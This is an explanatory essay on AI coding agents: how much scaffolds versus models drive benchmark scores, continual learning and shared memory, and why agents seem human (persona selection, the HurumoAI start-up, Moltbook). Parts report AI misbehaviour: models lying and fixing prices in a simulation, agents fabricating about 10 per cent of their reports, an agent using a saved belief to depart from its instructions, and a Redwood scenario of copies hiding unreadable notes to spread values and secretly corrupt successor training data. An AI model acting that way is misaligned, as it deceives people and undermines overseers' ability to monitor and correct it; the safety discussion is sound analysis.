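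In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Coding agents then spread through 2025 and 2026, most of them with simple scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes OpenAI's Codex as a simple loop that takes one action after another. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a simple loop at its core, though the main agent can start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products have long prompts with instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks, but the model decides what goes on the list.

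*November Inflection* (2026), an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. It quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand late that year after almost four decades of programming and now directs agents instead. The article credits Opus 4.5 and Claude Code together, without separating their contributions. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement people noticed came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models, and that METR missed this improvement because it tested every model in its own software.

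### Comparisons that change only one part

In February 2026 METR reported how the same models performed in different scaffolds. It tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, the simplest loop METR uses, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It then resampled its data at random many times and recalculated the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

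The essay could still be right about what people noticed, because METR's agents work alone, while the commercial products are designed for a person to check in. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help to a user who wasn't there. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and submitted its solution even though it had become clear at the last step that the solution was poor. A programmer at the keyboard would probably have told it to try something else.

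A single comparison of two scaffolds can mislead, because an agent often gets a different result when it attempts the same task again. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard software repairs, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning an identical set-up, while switching models changed 26 per cent.

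No scaffold was consistently the best. On a larger set of mostly easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, averaged over four models. Liu and Han also removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and then tried a release from a year earlier. Each time, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one.

Agents in these tests had no internet access, which is a strength of the study. In early runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71 per cent of their attempts. In comparisons that allow internet access, a scaffold could therefore score higher because it is better at finding the answer online.

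Dan and colleagues reached a similar result with three models on 642 tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The task explained 32 per cent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 per cent and the scaffold 0.3 per cent. The last two figures would probably be larger on harder tasks, because every combination of model and scaffold solved at least 84 per cent of these, which left little room for differences. Testing after the last edit also seems to matter more than the choice of scaffold. With the scaffold held constant, all three models had roughly double the odds of success in runs where they did this.

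Changing the model usually has a larger effect than changing the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8 per cent with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months later. The survey attributes a further 2 to 4 points to the private scaffolds that companies use for their published scores, and finds that more complicated scaffolds aren't reliably better.

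### Where the scaffold makes a large difference

Some studies find much larger effects, most of which have an identifiable cause. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. 34 attempts ended that way. With a different model, OpenCode outscored mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

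A model with little room in its prompt depends heavily on the scaffold that fills it. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited an agent's prompt to 20,480 tokens, which a few files can use up. One version of the scaffold supplied the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version solved 72 of 169 tasks, and the first solved 43. The same changes, unadjusted, also helped three other models.

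Scaffolds may also matter more outside software. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study by Jason Starace that used GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as searching for information and handling files. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. Even a simple loop needs some indication of when the job is finished. *AutoLab* (2026), which tests agents on long engineering and research problems where they keep improving a working program, found that models in mini-SWE-agent tended to submit their work too early, and rewrote the prompt to demand persistence.

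Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Liu and Han. They analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost in several fields, and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

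The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Liu and Han also found large differences in cost, up to fourfold for one model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task, although success rates differed by no more than 8 points. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark with one general scaffold, so the specialised designs had an obvious chance to do better. They also had Claude Opus run the analysis, and they describe the post as a first pass. Liu and Han's reruns are better evidence of where an agent's ability comes from, though the differences in cost may matter more to a company choosing what to buy.

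### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 results seem to contradict the coding results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent without its earlier reasoning and 99.9 per cent with it on the same day. The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry only its own notes from one move to the next. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness keeps the model's private reasoning and, when the conversation grows too long, uses compaction to replace older material with a summary.

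The two famous scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a model without that reasoning has to work out the game again before each move, so it benefits from thinking longer each time. Keeping the reasoning also cost less, at $17,332 for the maximum-effort run compared with $26,098 in the Standard harness.

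OpenAI had found the same problem with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. The official set-up had discarded that reasoning and also dropped the oldest messages when the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost track of its earlier thoughts and moves. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the outcome, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its explanation.

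Chollet accepts settings like these. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general features that any customer can use. That seems right, because neither of OpenAI's settings includes a planning routine or information about the games. They restore conditions the model had in training, since OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available.

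The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only partly right. The harness accounts for the gap between Astra's two scores, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3 per cent, though on a different set of games. Newer models also scored much higher without their makers' software. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives official scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2 per cent, and then Astra reached 62.7 per cent.

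Two companies claim even larger gains from scaffolds. NVIDIA reports that its AVO system raised Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly the same result with a loop and basic tools for running commands and handling files. Both companies were promoting their own products. The comparison with 30 per cent is fair only if they used the same games. ARC Prize takes its official scores from a semi-private set, while anyone can practise on the 25 public games. If the results hold up, the simplicity of the Strands scaffold suggests that Opus 5 already had most of the necessary ability and lacked a place to take notes and run code.

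More scaffolding doesn't always help. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), one winning entry got its best score with all of its extra scaffolding switched off.

### Whether "scaffolded" still describes the leading systems

The word "scaffolding" still fits if it means that a model needs software around it. An agent can't act without tools, and Astra's results show how much it loses when its software discards its reasoning. But in 2023 the word also suggested that the software did much of the planning, which no longer describes the leading coding agents well. Fan and Lan don't include planning in their list of jobs for the software around a modern agent. Two of the faculties Herd wanted to add were executive function, which has largely moved into the model, and memory of past events, which remains mostly outside it.

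Training can also make it hard to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, so that each improved the other. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. Part of such a model's skill lies in using a particular set of tools, and it makes little sense to credit that to the model or the scaffold alone. The strongest models seem to depend less on a particular scaffold, at least on software repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

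Some models now build part of the scaffold themselves. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one to handle combat, then one to predict the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. People can read these programs, as they could read AutoGPT's, but the trained model chose to write them and no person designed them.

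Herd's worry has therefore largely come true for planning. A developer can still read the commands, the saved notes and the goal in the prompt, and make the scaffold block a dangerous command whatever the model has planned. But the developer can't open a file to see why the agent chose one approach over another, or what would make it give up. The model's written reasoning may help explain those choices, but outsiders don't always see it. ARC Prize, which ran the tests, could not see the reasoning that Astra carried from move to move in its best runs.

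## Lasting memory and learning on the job

An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it starts each job with only its training and whatever text the scaffold supplies. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compares this to dense anterograde amnesia, in which people can't form new memories but may keep much of their old knowledge and skill.

A person with amnesia could do simple office work from written instructions, but even data entry has recurring errors and odd cases that an ordinary employee gradually learns. If a supervisor mentions that two fields often get swapped, the ordinary employee will remember next week. For the person with amnesia, the supervisor has to add that warning and every other one to the instructions. An agent that forgets also wastes computing power, because it has to work out a hard step again on Tuesday after solving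 it on Monday, and may fail the second time.

Current agents can save notes, as the one that repaired the sales report did, so they are more like a person with amnesia who carries a notebook. The notes help only if the agent writes down the right thing, finds it when it matters, and acts on it.

The missing ability is usually called continual learning, which means learning during use and retaining what was learned after the session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero in this area. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an October 2025 article quoted in the 2026 collection of researchers' views *Perspectives on continual learning*, predicts that continual learning will need a breakthrough but that ordinary engineering will fill every other gap it discusses. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave 2032 as his median date for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person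 does. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he saw a 50 per cent chance of this by the end of 2028.

Others think the gap is already closing. In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball reported that Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his earlier projects before starting a new one, and warned him about a data problem he had run into two months before. The same month Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, predicted that saved skills and long prompts would be good enough within the year.

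### Where an agent can keep what it learns

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on linked professional tasks, describes all the methods with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is everything the agent stores outside them, such as notes and past records. The new experience is e, and U is the procedure that turns it into an update. Most current agents change only s.

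The simplest way to give an agent lasting memory is to keep the full record of its earlier work in the prompt. Nobody has to decide in advance what will matter, and the model can connect any two events in the record. But prompts have a maximum length, and long ones are expensive. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, found that in simple customer-support jobs, supplying every earlier transcript cost 2.7 times as much as using no memory. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, doubts that a model could learn a whole new field of science through its prompt, because models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material unlike anything in their training data.

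Agents can instead write notes for themselves, which Claude Code can keep in a file called CLAUDE.md. The researcher Daniel Paleka recommends putting all useful feedback there and moving any section that grows too long into a separate "skill" file. Notes take few resources to keep, and people can read them. However, the agent has to guess what will be useful in later jobs, and much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to put in writing.

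A third method is to search a vector database, as BabyAGI did, for the stored passages most similar to the current task. The software often measures how similar two passages are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The passages with the highest scores go into the prompt. But the most similar passages aren't always the most useful. Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, gives the example of someone preparing for a cable technician's visit. The useful memory is that the last technician couldn't find parking, but a similarity search might as easily return the technician's name. The formula also ignores time. "Do X" and "X is done" have similar meanings, so a search for unfinished tasks may also return finished ones.

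Finally, developers can train the model on records of its own work, which changes θ. The knowledge then takes up no room in the prompt and can include habits that are hard to describe. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, known since 1989, in which training on new material damages old abilities. Herd wrote in 2025 that newer methods had almost eliminated it, but NeurIPS's *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents*, planned for 2026, still lists the loss of earlier skills under naive updates as a failing of today's agents. Cost is another obstacle. A reader of Herd's essay pointed out that a separately trained model for each user would have to run on particular machines, whereas a company can now send any request to any idle machine.

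### How well agents use their memories

A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. To separate learning from ability, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system with and without its earlier experience. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of them it doesn't need. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. They calculate the gain from experience as:

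gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25 per cent.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, gained 25.4 per cent across the six tasks. The same model gained only 18.2 per cent when it kept its own notes. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6 per cent and cost more than any other system. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. These results favour long prompts over specialised memory software, but only while the history fits in the prompt, and a year of office work probably wouldn't fit.

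Learning can also level off early. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. One practice task raised their success rate on harder tasks from 8–10 per cent to 28–40 per cent. Further practice, up to six tasks, added little.

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments for one professional role. In one task, the agent works out which bug fixes affect a company's chip and must later reuse that list to patch the chip and write to customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt at each assignment.

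These scores are weaker evidence of poor memory than they seem. To pass an assignment, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, 27 on average, and failing one assignment forfeits the rest of the series. An agent that satisfied each item 97 per cent of the time would pass only about 44 per cent of the assignments it attempted (0.97²⁷ ≈ 0.44), even if it remembered everything.

Several studies suggest that the weakest step is acting on a memory after finding it. In one of Mishra and Mishra's tests, an agent had to use a fact that had changed between sessions, such as an agreed refund. Similarity search put the latest value in the prompt 55 times, and the agent acted on it 30 of those times. Systems that overwrote old facts, or rewrote a summary after each session, were more reliable. Most of the testing used GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model, though a brief check with Claude Sonnet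 5 showed the same pattern.

*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 memory set-ups and found that when one failed, the evidence was retrievable ten times more often than it was missing. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that answered questions about long conversations almost perfectly but scored only 40 to 60 per cent when later tasks required them to use what they had learned. Better search alone therefore won't close the gap between recalling information and using it.

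Agents benefit more from instruction than from their own experience. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the model Mistral Large solved 13 tasks unaided. With lessons from its own experience it solved 16 at least once, and with lessons from instruction it solved 32. Its weights never changed. The model misapplied some lessons, because a rule general enough to help with a new case can also seem to fit one where it doesn't apply.

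### How a new belief can change what a goal means

A misapplied rule usually just spoils a task, and most of what an agent learns, such as which folder holds a certain kind of report, only helps it do its job. Herd worries about beliefs that change what an agent's goals mean in practice. For example, a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring about animals any more than before. In Herd's AI example, an agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and then applies its rules about helping and not harming people to many more beings.

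Suppose a company instructs an agent to cut its computing costs without harming people. Before release, testers give the agent a list of idle AI assistants, and it shuts them down and deletes their files, as the company wants. Months later, after a long discussion with a user, the agent saves the note "An AI with lasting memories is a kind of person." The next time it reviews costs, the scaffold retrieves this note. Deleting an assistant's memories now seems to count as harming a person, so the agent leaves the assistants running. It is still following the same instruction as it understands it. The release test was accurate for the agent at the time, which didn't yet have this belief.

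This can happen without anyone tampering with the agent, and it is hard to block because the ability to draw conclusions and save them is also what makes memory useful. An agent might also revise its beliefs by reflecting on its own goals, which would make the outcome harder to predict.

Herd had little direct evidence. He mentioned reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and thought ChatGPT's memory feature may have contributed, but he hadn't checked the reports closely. As of April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the way he had in mind. His argument shows that a belief can change behaviour in this way, but not how often it will. He suggested testing this by giving simple agents a memory in a text-based virtual world and watching which beliefs they form.

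### Values that spread through shared memory

The risk grows if thousands of copies of a model use the same memory. Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from Redwood Research, describes a model that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems, but only in some contexts. It usually does nothing important about this, but occasionally it saves a note, in a form people can't read, encouraging later copies to care about the issue. Some of those copies add their own notes. The rare attitude could then become common, and eventually strong enough for the model to secretly corrupt the data used to train its successor.

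Mallen argues that dangerous values are especially likely to spread through shared memory. A copy with long-term ambitions has a reason to influence later copies, and a copy that is only trying to finish a spreadsheet does not, so the ambitious copy's values are more likely to end up in the notes. Testers could miss this because it develops only after a long chain of notes and responses. They can fill a test memory with invented notes, but they can't easily reproduce months of copies responding to one another.

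Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example. It suggests giving groups of copies separate memories, erasing those memories periodically, and having a copy without access to the shared memory check the others' actions. That copy wouldn't pick up values spreading through the shared memory, but it might lack the information it needs to recognise a bad action.

"Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", a series of LessWrong posts from 2026, adds a more ordinary way for an agent's values to change. Developers can choose the training material before release, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The third post, "How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?", compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. Safety training and testing are now the last steps before release,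 and continual learning would add another stage of training after them.

For *Perspectives on continual learning*, the series surveyed ten people, one of whom asked it not to publish their answers. The five named respondents were Mallen, a staff member at METR, two PhD students, and an undergraduate with a research fellowship at Redwood. Not everyone answered every question:

| Question | Answers |
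|---|---|
| Will agents that learn continually be widespread within three years? | 5 of 7 gave it less than a 50% chance |
| Will the first transformative AIs be such agents? | 4 of 6 gave it more than a 50% chance |
| Will such agents, if built on language models, reflect on their goals? | 8 of 9 expected this |
| Will that reflection significantly change the goals of early transformative agents? | 3 of 7 expected this |

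"Transformative" here means able to do the work behind most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. The post calls the survey "fairly low-effort", and respondents were commenting on an earlier draft of the series. With so few respondents, the survey is better evidence of disagreement among these researchers than of what will happen.

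### Inspecting and editing what an agent has learned

These worries have a good answer when memories are written in ordinary language. The company in the example could search its agent's notes, find the sentence about AI and personhood, and delete it. Software could also check each note before the agent saves it. If these measures failed, the company could erase every note and return to the agent it originally tested. The series adds that developers can look for problems in readable memories as well as in an agent's actions and written reasoning.

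Agents' notes can be hard to monitor even when people can read them. One survey respondent warned that agents may write far more than people can review. A harmful note can also look innocent. For example, "The reviewer approves every request within a minute" may be a true and useful observation, but an agent could treat it as a reason to skip the review. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it has learned in a few files. Some memory systems also store vectors or internal numbers from the network, which people can't read directly.

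The reply mostly fails when learning changes the weights. A belief learned that way may be spread across many weights that also support other abilities, so there is no sentence to find and delete. Updates can also do damage without adding any bad belief. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in those same weights, so learning a new job could gradually overwrite it.

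A developer could restore an earlier copy of the weights, but would lose everything useful the agent had learned since. Testing after each update would help, but it would be expensive. Many evaluation and alignment techniques also assume a single unchanging model, as Chan notes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML. The series suggests adding a little training on the model's intended character after each day's learning, though it is uncertain how well this would work.

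According to the series, companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public agents whose weights can change without limit in ways nobody can read, but open-source versions will probably appear once the technique is common. If those are much more capable than agents with fixed weights, companies may release them too. It is unclear whether they would be, because *Continual Learning Bench* and *Continual Learning Exam* tested only agents with fixed weights. But the best system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, so developers have a strong reason to try changing the weights as well.

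## Why the agents seem human, and why that unsettles people

Saved notes give an agent something like a personal history, which is one of several reasons people find agents human-like. "Human-like" covers three kinds of likeness, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

An agent resembles people in manner if it talks as they do, with small talk and apologies. It resembles them in psychology if people can predict what it will do from what it seems to believe and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, much as a ruthless manager might. An agent resembles people in mechanism if the processing inside its network is like human thinking.

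An agent can talk like a person without having a person's psychology. In 2024 the journalist Evan Ratliff cloned his voice, connected it to a language model and had two copies phone each other. He described the calls in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026). One copy asked after the other's children by name and heard that they were doing soccer and art. It then said that its own children, who had the same names, were also doing soccer and art. The small talk was fine, but neither copy ever remarked on the coincidence, which would have astonished anyone who believed what the copies were saying.

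An agent can also sound human without working the way a human does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total, another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

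### Where the likeness comes from

The agents seem human mainly because of their training text. Most of it is by and about people, and a network can't predict it well without some model of what they know and want. Marks and colleagues gave the start of a story to an early version of Claude that had been trained only to predict text. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and doesn't know that he wants the same job. The model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference, an ending that depends on what he wants and what Linda doesn't know.

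In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds therefore suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. They illustrated the idea with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot can claim to have picked one without having done so. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. In the same way, a conversation is at first compatible with many characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

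Later training rules out most of the characters a language model could play in advance, because it uses conversations between a user and a single character called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that this training refines a character the model could already play, and that the character's traits then explain most of what users see. They call this the persona selection model. To predict how a training example will affect the model, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request.

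This explains an otherwise strange result. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it on request suggests obedience rather than malice.

The models also show traces of other characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock goal for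 dangerous AI in stories, and they think it extremely unlikely that anything in Claude's training rewarded it.

Anthropic goes further in its short summary of this work, describing human-like behaviour as the default and admitting that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. Ratliff disagrees. He thinks companies use later training to make agents impersonate people, partly for commercial reasons, and could have chosen otherwise. Both are partly right. Companies choose whether an agent has a first name and a warm voice, but no company would choose to have its model express panic and frustration when this makes it worse at a task, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did while playing Pokémon.

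The scaffold adds a goal, a record of the past and a place to write out reasoning, which reads like inner speech. It can also make an accidental detail permanent. Ratliff created an agent called Kyle Law with little more than the role of a startup founder. When he phoned and asked for some background, the model made up a degree from Stanford and jobs at two earlier startups. In twenty questions, the chatbot can name a different object on each run, but the scaffold saved Kyle's claims in a document called "Kyle's memory". The agent consulted this document in every later conversation, so it repeated the claims, and the repetitions were saved too. By early 2026 Ratliff thought the document was about 300 pages long.

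### Agents in groups

Agents look most human when they interact with one another, and three cases have shaped how the public sees them. In each case, people had arranged more of what happened than was obvious from the results.

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated town. They wrote a paragraph about each one's job and relationships. The scaffold logged everything an agent observed, and chose which memories to put in the next prompt by adding three scores:

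score = recency + importance + relevance

The language model rated the importance of each memory from 1, for events such as brushing teeth, to 10, for events such as a break-up. The scaffold also periodically had the model draw general conclusions from recent memories, and saved those conclusions with the other memories.

The most famous result was a Valentine's Day party. An agent called Isabella, who ran a café, invited others, the news spread, and five of the 12 invited agents came. Park and colleagues had given Isabella the intention to hold the party, though accounts of the study often present it as spontaneous. The researchers hadn't scripted the invitations, the gossip or who came. This was good evidence that memory and planning prompts let agents coordinate, but not that the agents wanted a party.

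Ratliff's experiment was less controlled. In June 2025 he and Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student, began building a company called HurumoAI, with Ratliff as the only human among its founders and staff. According to the Online Journalism Awards, they made its five agents with commercial tools, including ElevenLabs for voices. Ratliff says he gave each agent only a very basic role, though on Masters of Scale, another podcast, he also explained why he gave them certain personalities.

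He had hoped that the agents would run the company by themselves, but they did nothing until an email, a message or a calendar alert triggered them, and then they had trouble stopping. If someone asked about the weekend, each would describe a hike near San Francisco and reply to the others' messages about their hikes. This could go on for hours, until the account ran out of credit. The agents did write the code for a working app, and Kyle could find hundreds of investors and email them in about 15 minutes.

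They also invented work. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff said that roughly 10 per cent of what they reported was made up. Kyle gained over 300 connections through its posts on LinkedIn, the networking site, although it wrote in one post that hiring is easy and in another that hiring is hard. LinkedIn invited Kyle to speak to more than 500 of its staff by video and banned it the next day.

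The oddest behaviour came when Ratliff offered Kyle's job to Megan Flores, the agent in charge of sales. He expected flattery and instant agreement, but the agent replied that it didn't want to go behind Kyle's back. It often ended these calls by claiming to have another meeting. Other agents also made excuses when he criticised their work. He doesn't know why, but suspects that the training text contains many examples of people getting off the phone when a call becomes awkward.

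Ratliff warns against reading too much into stories like this. A few words in a prompt can change how an agent behaves, so people who haven't seen the prompt can't tell how much of a performance was staged. The warning applies to his company too, since he wrote the prompts and was making a show.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about lobsters called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. In *Into the mist*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared reading the site to reading Reddit if most of the posters were "aliens pretending to be humans". Meta was buying the site by 11 March, according to a Fortune headline.

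People had staged a good deal of this. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and a flaw in the site let anyone post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much of the activity people were directing. The agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even gaps. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

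CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Li scored Moltbook accounts by how irregularly they posted. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one that posts five times in a minute and then once more two days later scores about 2. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li reads as autonomous, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which he reads as human-influenced. None of the six viral themes he traced began with a clearly autonomous account. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which used similar wording.

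These percentages are rough. An agent also posts unevenly if its owner keeps closing the laptop it runs on, and Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional wording, were unrelated to timing. His main check was a 44-hour shutdown, but his account of it is inconsistent. He argues that irregular accounts came back first because people had to log every agent in again by hand, yet he explains a later burst of regular accounts by saying they needed no such help. The finding about viral themes is more useful because it casts doubt on the posts that made headlines.

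Even the Moltbook agents that nobody was steering by hand were following instructions from the site, which told each agent to fetch a checklist from its server at regular intervals and carry it out. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days and compared behaviour before and after the site changed these instructions. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became an explicit step on the checklist. Most authors (91.4 per cent) never returned to a thread they had started, and almost all agents (97.9 per cent) never posted in a community that matched their profile. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms.

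Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that Park's agents had goals, memories and a social setting, while Moltbook's had a short list of chores and no memory between sessions. The model can produce a humanlike manner in both places, but much of what looked like social life in Park's town depended on what the researchers had built around the model.

Even so, the agents' collective behaviour looks surprisingly human. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook until 6 October 2026. The rate of new comments on a post falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as researchers had found on Twitter. On Reddit, upvotes grow about in line with the number of comments, n, but on Moltbook they grow as n^0.79, so a post with twice as many comments gets only about 73 per cent more upvotes. These patterns are weak evidence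 about individual agents, because a feed that favours new posts might produce the same decline whoever is reading. The number of agents active each week has also fallen by more than nine tenths, from about 124,000 at launch.

Researchers disagree about whether each agent has a stable character. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that behaviour depends mostly on this file and hardly at all on how other agents respond. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that the agents posted more after a popular post and drifted from their stated personas as they interacted. Neither result comes from an experiment that gave identical agents different feedback, so the drift could have other causes, including owners changing the instructions.

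### Why it is unsettling

The usual explanation for this unease comes from a 1970 essay by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori. He proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more human-like, until it is almost but not quite convincing, when they suddenly like it much less. He called this drop the uncanny valley. One of his examples was a realistic artificial hand that shocks people when they shake it and find it cold. Mori relied on intuition and had no measurements. He was also writing about bodies and movement, which an agent that sends emails doesn't have.

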